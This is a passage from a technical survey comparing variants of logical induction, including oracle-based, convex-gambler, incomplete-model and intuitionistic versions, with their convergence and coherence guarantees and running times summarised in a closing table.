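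In this market, each basic sentence corresponds to one bit, and the price of a sentence is the probability that a random string of bits makes it true. To draw a string, the algorithm usually picks a random program to act as a trader, and the program outputs a condition on the bits. The algorithm then draws from the market's own distribution, restricted to strings that meet the condition. A trader that outputs φ as its condition when φ costs 40 cents is in effect spending $1 on 2.5 shares of φ. This procedure defines the market's distribution in terms of itself, and the oracle's answers supply a consistent solution.

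The trader class consists of programs that run for at most f(t) steps on day t, where the designer chooses f. Unlike ordinary traders, they must calculate their trades within this limit instead of only writing down a formula for them, and they can't risk more than $1 a day. Almost all the traders in the proofs of Garrabrant and colleagues can meet these conditions if f is large enough. The exceptions are the traders for conditioning and for unbiasedness from feedback on bundles of sentences. It is an open conjecture whether more cautious traders could replace them. For single sentences, the capped betting trader described earlier stays within the $1 limit if it halves its bets.

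Bounded oracle induction's prices are coherent on each day because they come from a probability distribution. But the method relies on the oracle to compute them and isn't tractable without it. To check whether a formula with n variables is satisfiable, the algorithm queries the oracle on whether a random assignment of truth values satisfies it with probability above 2^(−(n+1)). That probability is at least 2⁻ⁿ if any assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise, so the oracle answers correctly. An ordinary program that could answer all such queries in polynomial time would prove that P equals NP.

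### Forecasts from incomplete models

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, applies the market idea to a stream of observations. An *incomplete model* is a convex set of probability distributions over the whole stream, so it can predict some features and leave others open. For example, a model might require every second bit to copy the one before it and leave the rest unrestricted. Another might require only that each of three outcomes always has a probability of at least 10%.

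Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a single forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that is true. The parts a model leaves open can follow any rule, including one that reacts to the forecasts. In the copying example, a gambler can bet on a copy whenever the forecaster gives it a probability below 90%, and gains at least 10 cents per share each time. A forecaster that keeps this gambler's gain finite can therefore give a probability below 90% only finitely many times.

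The general proof uses gamblers that bet only when their model guarantees an expected gain of at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. They place no new bets while the best and worst possible results of their earlier bets differ by more than $1. This bounds their debts, as the limit of one unconfirmed share does for the provability trader.

The forecasts are coherent every day, and the models need not describe everything, but the designer has to decide in advance how far ahead the forecasts should be reliable. The existence proof also gives no algorithm. It uses an extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces, clears the market exactly, and does not address computational complexity.

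Kosoy's weights fall much more slowly than those in the original algorithm. A copy of gambler k with loss limit b has weight 1/((k + 1)² · b³), and the combined gambler can still lose at most about $2.71. If the billionth gambler is never down by $1 or more, it can gain at most about 3 × 10¹⁸ dollars, far less than the original weights allow.

### Gamblers that make pricing easy

An informal note, *on the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, proposes *convex gamblers*, a class for which pricing is tractable. Bayesian forecasting with a modest number of efficient hypotheses is efficient, but even a modest number of gamblers can require a fixed point that is hard to compute. Convex gamblers avoid this because their bets follow the downward slope of a convex function of the forecast. The coherence traders are convex gamblers whose function is half the squared gap.

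A sum of convex functions is convex, so a forecaster can clear a market of convex gamblers by minimizing one convex function. For an incomplete model, the function would measure the distance between the forecast and the model. The usual distance has sharp corners where the slope is undefined. The note suggests smoothing them but doesn't prove that the resulting gamblers make the forecasts converge to the model.

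Convex gamblers can't do everything ordinary traders can. For example, they can't enforce introspection. Let ψ be the claim that φ costs more than 70 cents today. The prices are right if φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs nothing, or if φ costs 90 cents and ψ costs $1. Averaging the two price lists gives 55 cents for φ and 50 cents for ψ, which is wrong, because ψ is then false and should cost nothing. But if a convex function is at its minimum on both correct lists, it is also at its minimum on their average, so a convex gambler that can't profit from either correct list can't profit from the wrong one.

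### Working code and selective trading

A Python package called `logicalinduction` runs the original algorithm, including its search through rational price lists, on small examples. The user supplies a trader with each new observation, because searching all possible programs for useful traders would make testing impractical. Even so, the running time is at least triply exponential in the number of sentences.

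The resulting market withstands only the traders that the user supplies. In the package's worked example, a trader buys a sentence whenever it costs less than 80 cents, so it stops buying at 80 cents. If this were the only trader, the price could stay at 80 cents even after the deductive process had proved the sentence. To prevent this, the user would have to add a trader that buys proved sentences.

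A designer could instead admit every trader that a neural network of a given size can represent. If the network's weights have a fixed number of digits, this class is finite but far too large to run in full. A network with a fixed number of inputs can't take in sentences that keep getting longer, so the class can't enforce timely learning for every efficient sequence.

Another proposal directs the traders towards a particular question. To decide φ, the algorithm would run the traders first on φ and then on other sentences, chosen at random according to how much their prices influence the price of φ. The proposal includes no proof or experiment showing that this would settle φ sooner.

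Such a scheme could weaken the guarantee for new theorems, as a simpler version shows. Suppose the algorithm updates each sentence's price on a random tenth of the days, using all the traders that deal in it, and keeps the old price in between. The price of a fixed sentence still converges, because the convergence trader can ignore the other days. A coherence trader that needs three sentences to update on the same day can act on only about one day in 1,000, but that is still often enough to correct their limit prices. But if φₙ is new on day n, nine times out of ten the market has neither traders nor an old price for it, so the guarantee for new theorems holds on only about a tenth of the days.

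### Quantified sentences and other logics

The market in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* turns a sentence such as "for every x there is a y with property P" into a game. One player picks values of x to make the sentence fail, and the other answers with values of y, until a simple calculation decides the winner. A share of the sentence gives its owner the right to play the defending side.

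Each agent's demand for a sentence depends only on that sentence's price and never rises as the price rises, so the market can price sentences one at a time. The paper proves that no polynomial-time agent can exploit the market, that every price converges, and that the price of a sentence approaches $1 if some program can win the game for it against every opposing program. Some true sentences have no such program, and for these the paper proves only that the price converges. The limit prices also can't obey all the usual laws of probability. For example, the probability that some number has a property should be the limit of the probabilities that some number up to 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has it, but this can't hold for every sentence.

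The earlier market, in which Alice buys at 70 cents and Bob sells, comes from a project to find out which logic prices would follow if the designer didn't build one in. So far the project has only a partial definition of the market and no theorems about its prices. Sam Eisenstat has devised an unpublished version of logical induction based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that "φ or not φ" is always true. In his version, the prices of φ and "not φ" don't have to add up to $1, although they do conditional on "φ or not φ".

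### Averages of inductors

The average of two inductors' prices need not be an inductor, as the earlier example from *the set of logical inductors is not convex* shows. A trader that buys the self-referring sentences priced near 75 cents and sells those priced near 25 cents gains about 25 cents per share.

The average keeps many of the guarantees. Its prices converge to coherent limits, and its price for the nth theorem on day n approaches $1. It is also non-dogmatic, since the average of two positive limit prices is positive. But it is not calibrated, because nearly all the self-referring sentences priced at about 75 cents are true.

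Not every weighted average of two inductors' limit prices can be the limit prices of a third inductor, because there are uncountably many weights between 0 and 1 but only countably many programs, and so only countably many inductors. The discussion below the post leaves open whether averaging works for rational weights. It also raises the question of whether averaging is safe if the traders in each market can see the other market's prices.

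With convex gamblers, averaging causes no such problem. If the gamblers' weights are fixed, the forecasts that clear the market are the minimum points of a single convex function, and the average of two minimum points is also a minimum point.

### A weaker criterion

*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that the original criterion excludes every market with constant prices. Abram Demski has described unpublished work with Eisenstat on a weaker criterion, *weak logical induction*, that admits constant prices. His description doesn't include the new definition of exploitation.

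A method is *universal* for a criterion if, for any deductive process, it uses the theorems revealed so far to set prices that meet the criterion. Demski reports from memory that every method universal for the weaker criterion is also universal for the original one, including methods that no program can carry out. He said the result might need further technical assumptions.

Constant prices can satisfy the weaker criterion for one deductive process, but no single set of constant prices satisfies it for every process. Suppose two deductive processes reveal the same theorems until day 1,000, when one reveals φ and the other reveals "not φ". No constant price for φ suits both. A designer who knew in advance which theorems would appear could choose suitable constant prices, but a method that has to learn the theorems as they appear must change its prices. If Demski's result is correct, weakening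 the criterion in this way therefore gives no new general-purpose algorithms, tractable or not.

### The variants compared

For convex gamblers and the Python package, "with suitable traders" means that the guarantee depends on which ones the designer includes.

| Variant | How it sets prices | Price of a fixed sentence converges | Coherence | Price of the nth theorem on day n | Frequencies of unpredictable sentences | Running time |
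|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | Searches for an approximate fixed point | Yes | In the limit | Approaches $1 | Yes | Not stated |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Takes the highest bid | Not proved | Not proved | $1, if sentences settle at once | In most rounds, if sentences settle at once | Order of g(t) · q(t) |
| Bounded oracle induction | Consults a reflective oracle | Yes | Every day | Approaches $1, within the traders' time limit | Yes, within the traders' time limit | Intractable without the oracle, unless P equals NP |
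| Incomplete models | Exact fixed point | Not proved | Every day | Only for observations that a listed model predicts | Only if a listed model specifies them | Not analysed |
| Convex gamblers | Minimizes a convex function | With suitable traders | With suitable traders | With suitable traders | With suitable traders | Tractable, but no bound stated |
| Python package | Searches for an approximate fixed point | With suitable traders | With suitable traders | With suitable traders | With suitable traders | At least triply exponential in the number of sentences |
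| Traders directed at one question | Not specified | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved | Not stated |
| Verification games | One sentence at a time | Yes | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved | Not stated |
| Market without a built-in logic | Exact fixed point | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved | Not proved | Not stated |
| Average of two inductors | Averages their prices | Yes | In the limit | Approaches $1 | Not proved, and calibration can fail | Both inductors' time |
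| Weak logical induction, universal version | Any method | Reported, unpublished | Reported, unpublished | Reported, unpublished | Reported, unpublished | Not stated |
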